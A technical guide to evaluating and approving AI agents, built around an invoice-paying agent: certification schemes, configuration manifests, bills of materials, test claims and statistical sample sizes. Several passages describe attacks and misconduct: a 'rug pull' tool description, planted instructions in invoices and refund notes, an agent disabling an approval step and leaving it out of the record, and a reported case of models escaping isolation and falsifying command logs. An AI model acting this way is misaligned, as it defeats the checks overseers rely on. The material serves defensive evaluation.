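Paying supplier invoices is not on the list, so the invoice agent probably needs no such assessment, and the lack of one is not evidence that the agent is ready or unready. If the company built a second agent to rank job applicants, the rules on high-risk systems would probably apply. The provider's assessment would cover the system's intended purpose, but the organisation using the system would have separate duties under the Act, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it.

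The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 at the latest for regulated products. Companies should check the current text before relying on either timetable. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to give technical information to companies that build on them. An evaluator can use this information, but it is not an approval.

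SR 11-7, guidance the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, set out how US banks should validate and monitor their models until US agencies replaced it in April 2026. According to Srivastava, a footnote in the new guidance places generative and agentic AI outside its scope. If so, a bank that used the invoice agent could not cite compliance with the new guidance as evidence that the agent was ready. The exclusion neither approves nor bans agents, and a bank could still use the older practices Srivastava describes, including validation before use, analysis of outcomes and written decisions about changes.

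### Autonomy certificates

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed a certificate that would be much closer to a sign-off for one configuration. It would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications (such as the model, prompts and tools) and its environment.

The five levels differ in what the user does. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work, and at level 2 a collaborator who shares it. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user. At level 4 the user only approves consequential actions and resolves obstacles, and at level 5 the user can only observe the agent or switch it off. The invoice agent and its clerk fit level 4 best.

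To get a certificate, the developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The third party, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. A change to the specifications or the environment could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then apply again, though this might be faster for a minor update. If the company gave the invoice agent a tool for editing supplier bank details, it would need to renew the certificate.

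The certificate would specify the configuration and environment needed for a sign-off, but only part of the oversight. The proposal includes no calendar date for it, and it would not show whether the agent pays the right supplier. An agent could ask for approval at the right moments and still send the clerk the wrong amounts. The clerk might also approve everything without reading it, a danger that Feng and colleagues leave as an open question.

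Another difficulty is that the autonomy test suggested by Feng and colleagues measures how much help an agent needs, whereas the certificate is about how much freedom its design allows. The evaluator first runs the agent without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, the evaluator adds user involvement until it does. With a threshold of 95%, an invoice agent that correctly matched 97% of invoices on its own would count as level 5, even though the payment server makes it wait for the clerk. Feng and colleagues offer the method as an early idea, and a working scheme would have to distinguish the help an agent needs from the freedom it is allowed.

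### Aircraft and security products

Aviation has long separated approval of a design from approval of each aircraft. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft design after checking drawings, calculations and test results against its safety standards. The certificate includes operating limitations and normally stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. An airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft, and the FAA issues a standard one if that aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

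The owner does not have to repeat the design tests. A new aircraft from an approved production line needs little further proof, although the FAA may inspect it. Its airworthiness certificate stays valid only while maintenance and alterations follow the rules, so an aircraft can lose its approval even if nothing is wrong with its design.

A finished agent usually has no equivalent of the type certificate, because each company combines its own prompt, tools and permissions. The model is more like an aircraft engine. The FAA certifies engine designs separately, and the aircraft's manufacturer must still show that the engine works safely as installed. Similarly, a well-tested model still has to work with the invoice agent's harness and payment server. But engineers can predict how an engine will behave under new conditions far better than anyone can predict how a model will. OpenAI's *Towards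 safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases, structured arguments that a risk is acceptable, as a goal, and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, ties approval to a product's settings as well as its version. The vendor writes a "security target" that defines the product, the threats it should resist and the assumptions about its surroundings, for instance that trained administrators run it. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body issues the certificate. The certificate applies to one version in its evaluated configuration, which is the setup described in the evaluation's guidance. A customer who turns on a feature that was off during the evaluation is no longer using the configuration the laboratory examined, even though the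 product is the same.

When the vendor changes the product, it writes an impact analysis. The certification body can extend the certificate to the new version if the changes have only a minor effect on security. Major changes need a new evaluation, which may reuse earlier results. Extending a certificate does not show that the product resists attacks invented since the evaluation, which the schemes treat as a separate question. Certificates under the main international recognition arrangement generally expire after five years.

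An invoice agent changes far more often than a firewall or a smart card, and a small edit to its prompt can have effects that a written analysis would miss. The written list of settings and assumptions is the part of firewall and smart card certification worth copying. If a vendor's certificate relies on a trained person reviewing every large payment, the company must show that its clerk is trained and has time to review those payments.

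### The case for general approval

Companies that use the same product would waste time if each ran every test itself. Suppose 200 companies use the same invoicing product, and a thorough test of how it responds to planted instructions takes ten working days. If each company ran the whole test, the total would be 2,000 days. If one laboratory ran it and each company spent two days checking its own prompt and permissions, the total would be 410 days.

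The saved work matters most to small companies, which may also do it badly. A business with one IT employee can't examine a model for hidden capabilities, and it has no access to the developer's training records or internal monitoring. The same person may build and evaluate its agent. Outside assessors can bring skill, access and some independence from the project. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements, which no small customer could make for itself, include a secure place to work on site and rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

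General evidence about a model also helps predict how a specific configuration will perform. In the medical experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model mattered more than the harness. A company would therefore be wrong to ignore poor results in a system card on the grounds that its own configuration is special.

Two vendors that passed the same tests under the same standard are also easier to compare than two vendors with their own checklists. Developers' risk reports are much harder to compare. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify, and that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are unsettled. Even a careful outside reviewer has no agreed standard for judging such a report.

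These are good arguments for reusing evidence, but the company still has to make its own decision. An evaluator can reuse a result if the tested version matches the one in use, the conditions the result depends on also hold in the company, the evidence is recent enough, and the record shows what the testers did. Otherwise, the result can still help the evaluator choose tests. For the invoice agent, the division would look roughly like this.

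| General approval | What the sign-off may take over | What the company must show afresh |
|---|---|---|
| System card for the same model version | General abilities, known weaknesses and the developer's safety results | Correct payments with the company's prompt, harness, tools and records |
| Developer's risk report, with any outside review | The assessment of catastrophic risk, with the reviewer's reasons and doubts | How often the agent makes ordinary errors, and what they cost |
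| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate held by the company | The existence of a working process for assessing AI and handling changes | That staff followed the process for this agent, and what they found |
| AIUC-1 certificate for the vendor's agent | Recent test results for the parts that the company uses unchanged | The effect of added tools, prompts and permissions, and of changes since the last test |
| EU conformity assessment, where the Act requires one | The provider's technical file and instructions, for the intended purpose | That the company's use fits that purpose, and that its own staff can oversee it |
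| Autonomy certificate, if someone creates such a scheme | The highest level of autonomy in the stated configuration and environment | That the agent pays correctly and the clerk catches errors |
| Common Criteria certificate for a component, such as the payment server | The security functions evaluated in that version and configuration | That the server runs with those settings, and that it refuses payments above 1,000 euros without the clerk's approval |

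## Recording the configuration so that evidence can be tied to it

To check that the agent the company will run is the one that produced the test results, an evaluator needs a written record of both configurations. This record, the manifest, identifies every component of a configuration by version or hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so changing "1,000 euros" to "10,000 euros" in the invoice agent's system prompt gives the file a different hash.

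The builder lists the components in a manifest, along with a hash of each file, and then computes a hash of the manifest itself. This last hash identifies the whole configuration. The evaluator records it on every test result, and the approver records it in the sign-off. An edit to any listed file leads to a new manifest with a new identifier, so people are less likely to mistake old results for results about the new configuration.

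A hash shows that a file changed but not how much, because fixing a typo changes the hash as completely as deleting a safety rule does. Nobody can rebuild a file from its hash either. Gertler and colleagues therefore want organisations to keep the files themselves, so that an authorised reviewer can look up what each hash stands for.

### Three strengths of identification

A hash of the contents is the strongest kind of identification, because the company can check it without trusting anyone. A version label that someone else controls is weaker, because its owner can change the contents without changing the label. A model name ending in "latest", for example, refers by design to whatever the supplier released most recently, so a manifest should use the exact dated name. A description is the weakest, because it can fit very different situations. "A clerk reviews payments above 1,000 euros"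 is true whether the clerk checks each purchase order or clicks "approve" 80 times in a row.

| Component | What identifies it | What escapes identification |
|---|---|---|
| Model and provider version | Hash of the model file if the company runs it; otherwise the supplier and exact dated name | For a hosted model, the supplier's serving software, added instructions and filters |
| Sampling settings | The values sent with each request | Defaults for any value the request leaves out |
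| System prompt and templates | Hash of each file | Text that the harness inserts during a run |
| Harness | Hash of the code and of the libraries it uses | Settings that someone can switch remotely |
| Tools | Hash of the code, and of the names, descriptions and input formats that the model sees | The behaviour of services on other companies' servers |
| Permissions and credentials | Hash of the exported access rules; the name and scope of each account, without its password or key | Rights that the account inherits from a group or another system |
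| Retrieval sources | Source, filters and index version; hash of any frozen copy | Records that change after the test |
| Memory | Hash of the starting contents and of the rules for storing and deleting | What the agent stores later |
| Safeguards | Hash of automatic checks and their settings; the written procedure for human ones | How carefully people follow the procedure |
| Monitoring | Hash of the logging and alert settings; the person who receives alerts | Whether that person acts on them |
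| Environment and network access | Hash of the system image (the packaged operating system and software), resource limits and list of allowed addresses | Load on live systems and the content at allowed addresses |

Sampling settings control, for example, how randomly a model picks its words and how long it reasons. They are easy to forget. Neither the core fields that Gertler and colleagues propose nor Srivastava's list of components has a separate entry for them. The builder should set every value explicitly, because the supplier can change a default without changing the model's name.

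The manifest's accuracy also depends on where the builder gets its entries. AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that manual edits in individual environments make test and production systems diverge. If the builder copies the permissions from a design document, the manifest may describe a system that no longer exists. Exporting them from the running system avoids this. The same guidance warns against embedding prompts in application code. A prompt in its own file can have its own hash and version history.

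AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends recording the author, a description of the change and a reference to the evaluation results for each version of a prompt or permission. It lists treating prompt changes as low-risk among common mistakes.

### Hosted models and remote tools

A company that runs an open model on its own servers can hash the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The weights of a hosted model stay with the supplier, and the company receives only the model's output. The builder should then record everything around the model that the company can see:

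- the supplier, the exact model name, and the address and region of the service
- any build identifier that comes back with the answers
- the dates of the tests
- how much notice the supplier gives before it changes or withdraws a version

It also helps to save a few dozen fixed test invoices with the agent's answers, so that someone can repeat them later and compare.

Even if a hash identified the exact weights, the agent's behaviour could still vary. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes listing weights in an inventory of an agent's parts, but notes that version numbers cannot fully describe how the weights behave. Bjarnason and colleagues got different scores from identical configurations. The manifest identifies what the evaluator tested, but measuring how much the agent's behaviour varies requires repeated runs.

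Remote tools raise a similar problem. Agents often reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that an outside MCP server is more than an installed package, because its tool names, descriptions and input formats directly affect what the agent plans and does. Gertler and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this, the "rug pull", in which a tool changes after the customer has vetted it but is still trusted.

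Suppose the invoice agent's supplier lookup also checks each tax number with an outside register. The company can't hash the register's code, but its harness receives the tool's description as text and can hash that. If the register's operator adds "listed suppliers need no further check" to the description, the hash changes, and the builder can find out before the model starts skipping checks. The hash would not reveal a change in the register's answers. To detect that, the builder needs a saved set of tax numbers and the answers the register gave for them during testing.

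If the company can download an add-on, it can keep its own copy and hash the contents. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes an inventory for skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. The inventory records each skill's content hash, version, declared permissions and dependencies.

### Where to draw the boundary

A manifest can omit something the agent depends on. Suppose the builder leaves out the script that copies supplier records into the lookup tool every night. A colleague edits the script, closed accounts start to appear as active, and the agent pays them even though every entry in the manifest still matches. Srivastava treats such an undeclared dependency as a defect in the record. In his scheme, each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on, and nobody may assume that evidence with an empty list is still valid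 after a change.

A manifest can also cover too much. If the builder hashes the whole supplier database, the identifier changes as soon as the company adds a supplier, and the sign-off might last less than a day. Staff would soon learn to ignore mismatches, including those caused by important changes.

Gertler and colleagues deal with this by listing what may change and what may not, who can authorise a change, and what enforces the rule. For the invoice agent, purchasing staff could add orders and suppliers freely, but a new prompt, tool or payment limit would need a new manifest. They define a change as material if it alters the configuration of any of their eight harness components, the paired model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. They do not require a record of every model output or tool call.

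This definition is harder to apply to memory. A new rule about what the agent remembers is clearly material, but a single new memory may or may not be. One workable approach is to count anything that tells the agent how to work as part of the configuration, and to leave out facts about individual cases. For example, a stored note that an invoice arrived twice is a fact, but a note that "this supplier's invoices are always correct" works as an instruction. The company should either prevent the agent from saving notes that work as instructions or treat each one as a change to the configuration. This approach doesn't cover instructions that a fraudster writes into an invoice, because the invoice isn't part of the configuration, so the evaluator has to test for those separately.

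For data that change every day, the company has three options.

The evaluator can freeze the purchase orders and supplier records by copying them on one day, hashing the copy and running the tests on it, so that anyone can repeat the tests later. In live use, freezing suits material that changes slowly, such as the payment policy, but an agent with frozen purchase orders couldn't match next week's invoices.

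The company can also limit where the data come from and what form they take. For example, it could state in the manifest that supplier records come only from the purchasing database, that only named staff accounts can edit them, and that each record has a fixed set of fields with no free text. The company can hash the rules that enforce these limits, though not the records themselves. A record that follows these rules could still contain the wrong bank account.

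The remaining option is to test over a range of database states. The evaluator could copy the database in a quiet month, at the end of the financial year and in the week after a large import, and add versions with more duplicates. The manifest then records the range, say 8,000 to 12,000 suppliers with up to 4% duplicates. The results give little assurance about a database with 10% duplicates, which the company might acquire by buying a competitor.

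The invoice agent probably needs frozen copies for the tests, limits on the live data, and several copies that span the conditions it will meet. This is an engineering judgement, and the right mix depends on how much harm a wrong record could cause.

Small changes inside the permitted limits can still add up to a large one. Srivastava says his scheme does not model this and advises organisations to set a limit on cumulative change. The invoice company might, for instance, write a new manifest once a fifth of its supplier records have changed since the test.

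### Connecting test results to the configuration

The same agent can get a different score if someone corrects the scoring script or swaps the test cases. Chatrath and colleagues therefore attach each result to an "evaluation lineage" that identifies the test as well as the agent. It records the workflow and the population of cases, the agent and model configuration, the environment, the scoring method and definition of success, and the signal used to decide which cases go to a person. The identifiers are hashes of code versions and software images, and the seeds (starting numbers) for random sampling. A later correction creates a new record and leaves the old one unchanged.

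They record deployment assumptions, such as the target reliability, the cost of review and how often the human reviewer gets a case right, with the conclusion rather than in these records. The same measurements can then support several conclusions. Suppose the invoice agent handles 1,600 of its 2,000 weekly invoices alone and gets 97% of them right in testing, or 1,552. The clerk handles the other 400. If the company assumes that the clerk gets 90% right, the total is 1,912 correct invoices, or 95.6%. If it assumes 80%, the total is 1,872, or 93.6%. The company can change this assumption without running the agent again, and anyone can see which part of the figure is a guess.

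In the clinical study, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right. The agents never beat that rate on the cases they kept, so no way of dividing the work could exceed 90% accuracy. A reader who couldn't tell assumptions from measurements might mistake this limit for a finding about clinicians.

Srivastava's version is a register with an entry for each piece of evidence. Each entry names the claim, the test and its traces, the tested conditions, the date, the owner, the uncertainty and a review date. It also records the exact configuration: model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow, data, controls and monitoring. Chatrath and colleagues do not list monitoring, and Srivastava's configuration list does not include the scoring method or random seeds, but an evaluator can easily use both lists.

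The evaluator also needs to record how the tested setup differed from the one that will run. Gertler and colleagues cite a preliminary result from OpenAI that its models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside their task could be more than 100 times lower with a production harness and system prompt than in the research setup. The figure comes from the developer and applies to one evaluation, but it shows how misleading a result can be if the record omits which safeguards were on.

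### Configurations that change during a run

Some agents edit their own instructions, tools or settings as they work, so a manifest from the start of a run may be wrong by the end. The portable harness description from Gertler and colleagues handles this with five records: what the builder released, which parts may change, the configuration when a run begins, each material change during the run, and the configuration and outcome at the end. A change record gives the old and new values, who or what requested the change, who authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it.

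If the invoice agent can't edit its own setup, the change record should stay empty. The start-of-run record is still useful, because an administrator may have overridden a setting since the release.

Few companies could adopt the whole scheme without extra work. Gertler and colleagues filled in an example for Claude Code from public documentation and noted that the harness does not produce any of the three run-level records itself. Their evidence for the eight components comes from coding agents, and they only hypothesize that the same components can be used for other work.

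One recommendation is to generate the description from the live configuration, since a description maintained by hand soon goes out of date. But an agent that can switch off an approval step might also leave that change out of the record. The log should therefore accept new entries but no changes to old ones, and it should be stored where the agent cannot write to it. A separate system should also observe the configuration. Even a protected log can contain false entries. After OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during security tests in July 2026, an independent investigation found that agents had shared ways to make the recorded command differ from the one they ran. It found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Signatures and run-time comparison with the manifest address part of this problem.

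### What bill-of-materials standards can express

Software companies already exchange machine-readable lists of components, called bills of materials. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. If the manifest used one of these formats, existing tools could read it and check its components against known vulnerabilities.

The CycloneDX format added support for AI, configuration and data components in 2023, according to OWASP CycloneDX's version history. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7, which covers software, hardware, services, dependencies and machine learning models. A builder can therefore use it to list the invoice agent's model, its libraries and the outside tax register. The format has no dedicated field for the rule that payments above 1,000 euros go to the clerk. The builder can add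 the rule as a custom property, but another company's software won't be able to interpret it.

SPDX has a similar gap. Its AI profile documents a model's architecture, training data, performance and runtime requirements, and its Services profile covers online services, which suits hosted models. SPDX released the first candidate for version 3.1 for testing in January (SPDX, 2026). In February, *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) still listed security use cases for AI agents as planned for the second candidate.

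OWASP has a separate project to extend these formats to agents. Its *Inspect with AgBOM* describes an inventory of an agent's tools, models, capabilities and dependencies. The example in *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, labelled "work in progress", lists a finance agent as a service with extra properties. *AgBOM with SPDX* has no mapping yet, only a request for help.

CycloneDX 2.0 should fit agents much better. OWASP CycloneDX's preview describes fields for what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval, along with a record of what it has done. The preview lists autumn 2026 as the release date and December as the expected date of Ecma's approval, so a company that needs a manifest now can't count on its tools supporting version 2.0.

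In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tried to measure the gap by scoring each format on 16 items a bill of materials might cover, with one point for full coverage and half a point for partial coverage. Software bills of materials scored 1, the two AI versions scored 1.5 and 2, and their own format scored 14. The comparison favours their format because they chose the items, and 13 of the 16 are agent features on which they gave every other format zero. One of those zeros is for prompts, although *MCP Pitfall Lab* describes existing AI bills of materials as covering prompts and inference settings. It is still plausible that the other formats cover permissions, approval rules and credentials less fully than theirs does.

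Their test of change detection is more useful. They described 13 open-source agents in their format, made 33 changes, such as removing an approval step or adding a tool, and ran a program that compares versions. The program found and correctly classified all 33. All the changes were to fields in the format, so the test shows only that software can easily compare well-structured manifests. It could not show whether anyone would notice a change that the manifest omits, and Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their format depends on accurate declarations. Builders can mark a field as unknown, which is better than leaving it blank because a reviewer can see that someone looked.

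For now, the invoice company could use a standard bill of materials for the software and link it from a manifest of its own.

### A manifest for the invoice agent

The table shows a shortened manifest with invented hashes, cut to their first four characters. A full manifest would also include its own identifier, date and author, the reason for the latest change, and the location of the stored files.

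| Entry | Recorded value | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier's exact dated model name; tests ran 2–13 November 2026 | Label (weak) |
| Sampling settings | All values set in file 4d81 | Hash |
| System prompt | Version 7, file a90c | Hash |
| Harness | System image 1f6b, including libraries | Hash |
| Order lookup, payment and email tools | Code 77e2; descriptions b04d | Hash |
| Supplier lookup | Code 2ce8; outside tax register at a fixed address, description c35a | Hash for the code and description; label for the register (weak) |
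| Permissions | Access rules 08bd, exported from the live system | Hash |
| Orders and supplier records | Live purchasing database, edited only by staff accounts; three test copies 61f0, d7a3, 3b9e | Hash for the copies; description for the live data (weak) |
| Memory | Empty at the start of each invoice and deleted at the end; rule in the harness code | Hash |
| Payment limit | 1,000 euros, server settings e2f4 | Hash |
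| Clerk's approval | Procedure version 3; two trained clerks, at most 80 approvals each per day | Hash for the procedure; description for the practice (weak) |
| Monitoring | Alert settings 5b19; alerts go to the head of accounts payable | Hash for the settings; description for the response (weak) |
| Network access | List of allowed addresses 93aa | Hash |
| May change without a new manifest | Orders and suppliers that staff add within the tested range | Description, with limits in the database rules |

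Some weak entries matter more than others. If the supplier changed the model without telling the company, the payment limit would still hold, but the change could affect every invoice below it. The company should therefore get the supplier to commit to giving notice of changes, and should rerun its saved test invoices often.

The tax register is easier to deal with. The company could have the harness send an invoice to the clerk whenever the register's description changes or its answer has an unexpected format.

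The clerk's entry is the hardest to strengthen, since no file shows how much attention a person gives the sixtieth approval of the day. The company can record the procedure, training and workload, and the evaluator can test how many planted errors the clerks catch under those conditions.

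## Setting the claims, the thresholds and the number of tests

The manifest identifies what the evaluator will test. Before running any tests, the evaluator also has to write down what the agent must do, how often it may fail and how many cases the test needs. A task description such as "Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and pay them" is not enough to settle any of these. It leaves out whether paying an invoice twice counts as a success and what the agent should do when the supplier lookup is down.

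### From a job description to claims

A claim is a testable statement about the configuration, with a pass threshold that the evaluator fixes before testing. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support service that accepts a given version only if there is 95% confidence that serious failures affect fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations. This claim specifies the users, the version, what counts as one case and which failures matter. Zhao also wants the evaluator to decide where a case ends and whether handing it to a person counts as success.

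For the invoice agent, a case is one invoice, from its arrival until the agent pays it, rejects it or sends it to the clerk. The company might start with these claims.

| Part of the job | Claim | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The agent pays the right supplier the right amount, once | Wrong payments on fewer than 1% of invoices |
| Forbidden actions | The agent never emails one supplier's bank details to anyone else | No violation |
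| Limits of authority | The agent never gets more than 1,000 euros paid on an invoice without the clerk's approval, even by splitting the payment | No violation |
| Tool failure | When the supplier lookup is down, the agent does not pay, and tells the clerk | Fewer than 5% of outages mishandled |
| Hostile text | Instructions hidden in an invoice do not change whom the agent pays or emails | No violation |

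Writing the claims can expose a gap before any test runs. The payment server checks each payment separately, so it would let the agent pay a 3,000-euro invoice in three parts. The builder would have to make the server add up the payments on each invoice.

A single violation refutes a "no violation" claim, but no number of clean tests can prove it. Srivastava illustrates this with an invented refund agent. Three of 20 notes with planted instructions made the agent request a refund above its limit, which refuted the claim that a note could not override the policy. After the builder added a separate authorisation service, none of 60 forced requests went through. This result supported a claim about how often the service fails, but whether the absolute ban on unauthorised refunds was met remained unresolved because there was no evidence from realistic use.

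Tool failure needs its own claim because agents often handle it badly. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. On average across 14 models, about 80% of failed runs were classed as failures to recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, found that most models coped well with randomly injected tool failures, and that rewording the instructions was more likely to cause trouble. The two results are compatible, since an agent can retry after a timeout and still mishandle a lookup that finds no supplier. The evaluator should test both kinds of failure and also vary the wording and layout of the invoices.

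### One yes-or-no result for each case

A test run produces many measurements, but calculating a failure rate requires a single yes or no for each case. In READY, the method of Chatrath and colleagues, an evaluator program turns the trajectory into a list of measurements, and a success rule then specifies which of them must hold. One such rule in the clinical audits requires a correct verdict and no disqualifying defect in how the agent reached it. The other measurements stay in the record to help the builder find faults.

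For the invoice agent, the measurements could include the payee, the amount, the number of payments, whether the agent looked up the supplier first, and the time taken. Suppose that in a test of 500 invoices, the agent pays the wrong amount on six and pays three twice, and two invoices have both errors. On another four, it pays correctly without looking up the supplier. If the rule covers only outcomes, seven invoices fail, or 1.4%. If it also requires the lookup, 11 fail, or 2.2%.

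There is a good case for requiring the lookup, because skipping it did no harm on four genuine invoices but could do harm on a false one. The order of steps also matters, since looking up the supplier after paying gives no protection. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied much more in the order in which they took them.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, go further and count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. This is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached the answer. Recorded tool calls are a safer basis for the rule.

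They also count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. That is sensible, but an agent that sent every invoice to the clerk would then pass. The company can prevent this by adding another claim, for example that the agent handles at least 80% of invoices alone.

Li and colleagues require every check on a task to pass, including checks that the agent changed nothing it should have left alone. An average would let good results hide bad ones. For the same reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a high average.

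### Fixing the threshold first

The company should base the threshold on the harm it can accept. At 2,000 invoices a week, a 1% rate of wrong payments means 20 a week, and a 0.1% rate means two. If each wrong payment costs 200 euros after recoveries, the company would lose 4,000 euros a week at the first rate and 400 at the second. It can also compare these rates with the error rate of the staff who pay invoices now.

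The threshold needs to be set before the test, because anyone who sets it after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the agent meets. In Srivastava's example, an early test had no failures in 25 forced refunds, which left a failure rate of up to 13.7% plausible. His threshold was 10%, so the claim stayed unresolved. If he had raised the threshold to 15% after the test, the same 25 refunds would have supported the claim. The success rule also needs to be set in advance. With a threshold of 2%, the 500 invoices above pass under the outcome rule but fail under the rule that requires the lookup.

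Chatrath and colleagues apply the same discipline to the test cases. They tune the agent's oversight policy on one set of cases, freeze it, and use held-out cases only for the final test. The agent passes only if the confidence bound meets the target, so an average that meets it isn't enough. If someone changes the policy after seeing the final results, the next test needs new cases. A builder who corrects the prompt for the seven invoices that went wrong and then reruns them learns that the correction works on those seven, but learns very little about how the agent will handle next week's invoices.

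### How many clean cases are enough

The simplest test allows no failures. Suppose the agent fails on a share *p* of invoices. It gets one randomly chosen invoice right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent invoices right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound at confidence *c* is the failure rate at which a clean test would have a probability of only 1 − *c*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *c*, so *p* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

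At 95% confidence, this gives the following numbers.

| Clean cases needed | Failure rate is below | At 2,000 invoices a week |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 200 failures |
| 299 | 1% | 20 failures |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2 failures |

When no test case fails, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) approximates the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, as 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many cases.

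The 95% describes how the test performs. An agent that fails on 1% of invoices or more has at most a 5% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. The probability that a passing agent's failure rate is below 1% also depends on how good agents usually are when they reach the test, so it may not be 95%.

A higher confidence level requires more cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, needs about 45 clean runs to bound the failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the formula requires 59. For 60 clean cases, Srivastava's bound is 6.0%, whereas the formula gives 4.9%, because his 95% interval is two-sided and leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The evaluator should state whether the threshold refers to a one-sided or two-sided interval.

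### Allowing a few failures

A test that allows no failures often rejects good agents. If the invoice agent's true rate of wrong payments is 0.2%, it makes about four a week, far fewer than the 20 the company would accept. Yet its chance of getting through 299 invoices without a failure is 0.998^299, or about 55%, so the company would reject it almost half the time.

A longer test can allow some failures and still give the same protection. To find its length, the evaluator considers an agent that fails on exactly 1% of cases and adds up the probabilities that it fails 0 times, once, twice and so on, up to the allowed number of failures. The sum is that agent's chance of passing, and the test is long enough when it is 5% or less.

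| Failures allowed | Invoices needed | Chance that an agent with a 0.2% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

An agent with a true rate of 1% passes each of these tests about 5% of the time, so the extra invoices only make the company less likely to reject a good agent. If each test invoice takes a few seconds to run and a script checks the result, 773 invoices are probably worth running. If an accountant has to check each one by hand, the company may prefer 473.

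The evaluator has to choose the row before starting. If the evaluator tests 299 invoices and, when exactly one fails, continues to 473 and applies the second row, an agent with a 1% failure rate has two ways to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. *CORE-RL* suggests saving effort by adding cases only while success still looks possible, which is reasonable if the evaluator plans the stages in advance and uses a bound that allows for them. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes a method whose bounds stay valid however often someone looks at the results, though such bounds are usually wider for the same number of cases.

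Repeated attempts by the builder cause a similar problem. If the builder submits five versions, all with a true failure rate of 1%, and the evaluator tests each on 299 new invoices, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The record should therefore include the versions that failed.

Requiring several claims to pass does not weaken the test in this way, because an agent that breaks one of the claims still has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that claim.

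### Repeated runs of the same case

Only independent cases count in the formula, so running the same case again does not add to the total. Suppose the evaluator runs 60 different invoices five times each and sees no failures. The bound is 4.9%, or up to 97 wrong payments a week, because there are only 60 independent cases. Treating the 300 runs as separate cases would wrongly give a bound just under 1%.

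An agent that is confused by a certain layout will tend to fail on it in every run. Five clean runs on an easy invoice don't show how the agent would handle a difficult one that isn't in the test. The evaluator could count all 300 runs separately if failures were random from run to run, but cannot assume that they are. Chatrath and colleagues therefore group all the runs of a case together when they calculate a bound.

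In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of 10,140 runs, 20 on each task. If the runs were independent, the standard error of this figure (its typical sampling error) would be about 0.5 percentage points. After allowing for the repeated tasks, the researchers report 1.9 points, so the 10,140 runs measured the average only about as precisely as 610 independent runs would.

Repeated runs measure consistency, usually as pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of the same task. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.95^8, or 66%. If it instead always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 90% of the time on the other half, its average is still 95%, but its pass^8 is about 72%, the average of 100% and 0.9^8 (43%).

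If each agent paid each invoice once, both would make the same number of errors a week, but the second agent's errors would all fall in one half of the invoices. The claim about wrong payments should use the single-run failure rate, which measures how often a payment is wrong, rather than pass^k, which measures how often the agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to estimate pass^k from more than *k* runs. For each task, the estimate is the fraction of all possible sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs and *k* = 2, that is 36 of 45 pairs, or 80%. The evaluator then averages these estimates across tasks. Each run must start from the same state, because an agent that finds the invoice already paid is doing a different task.

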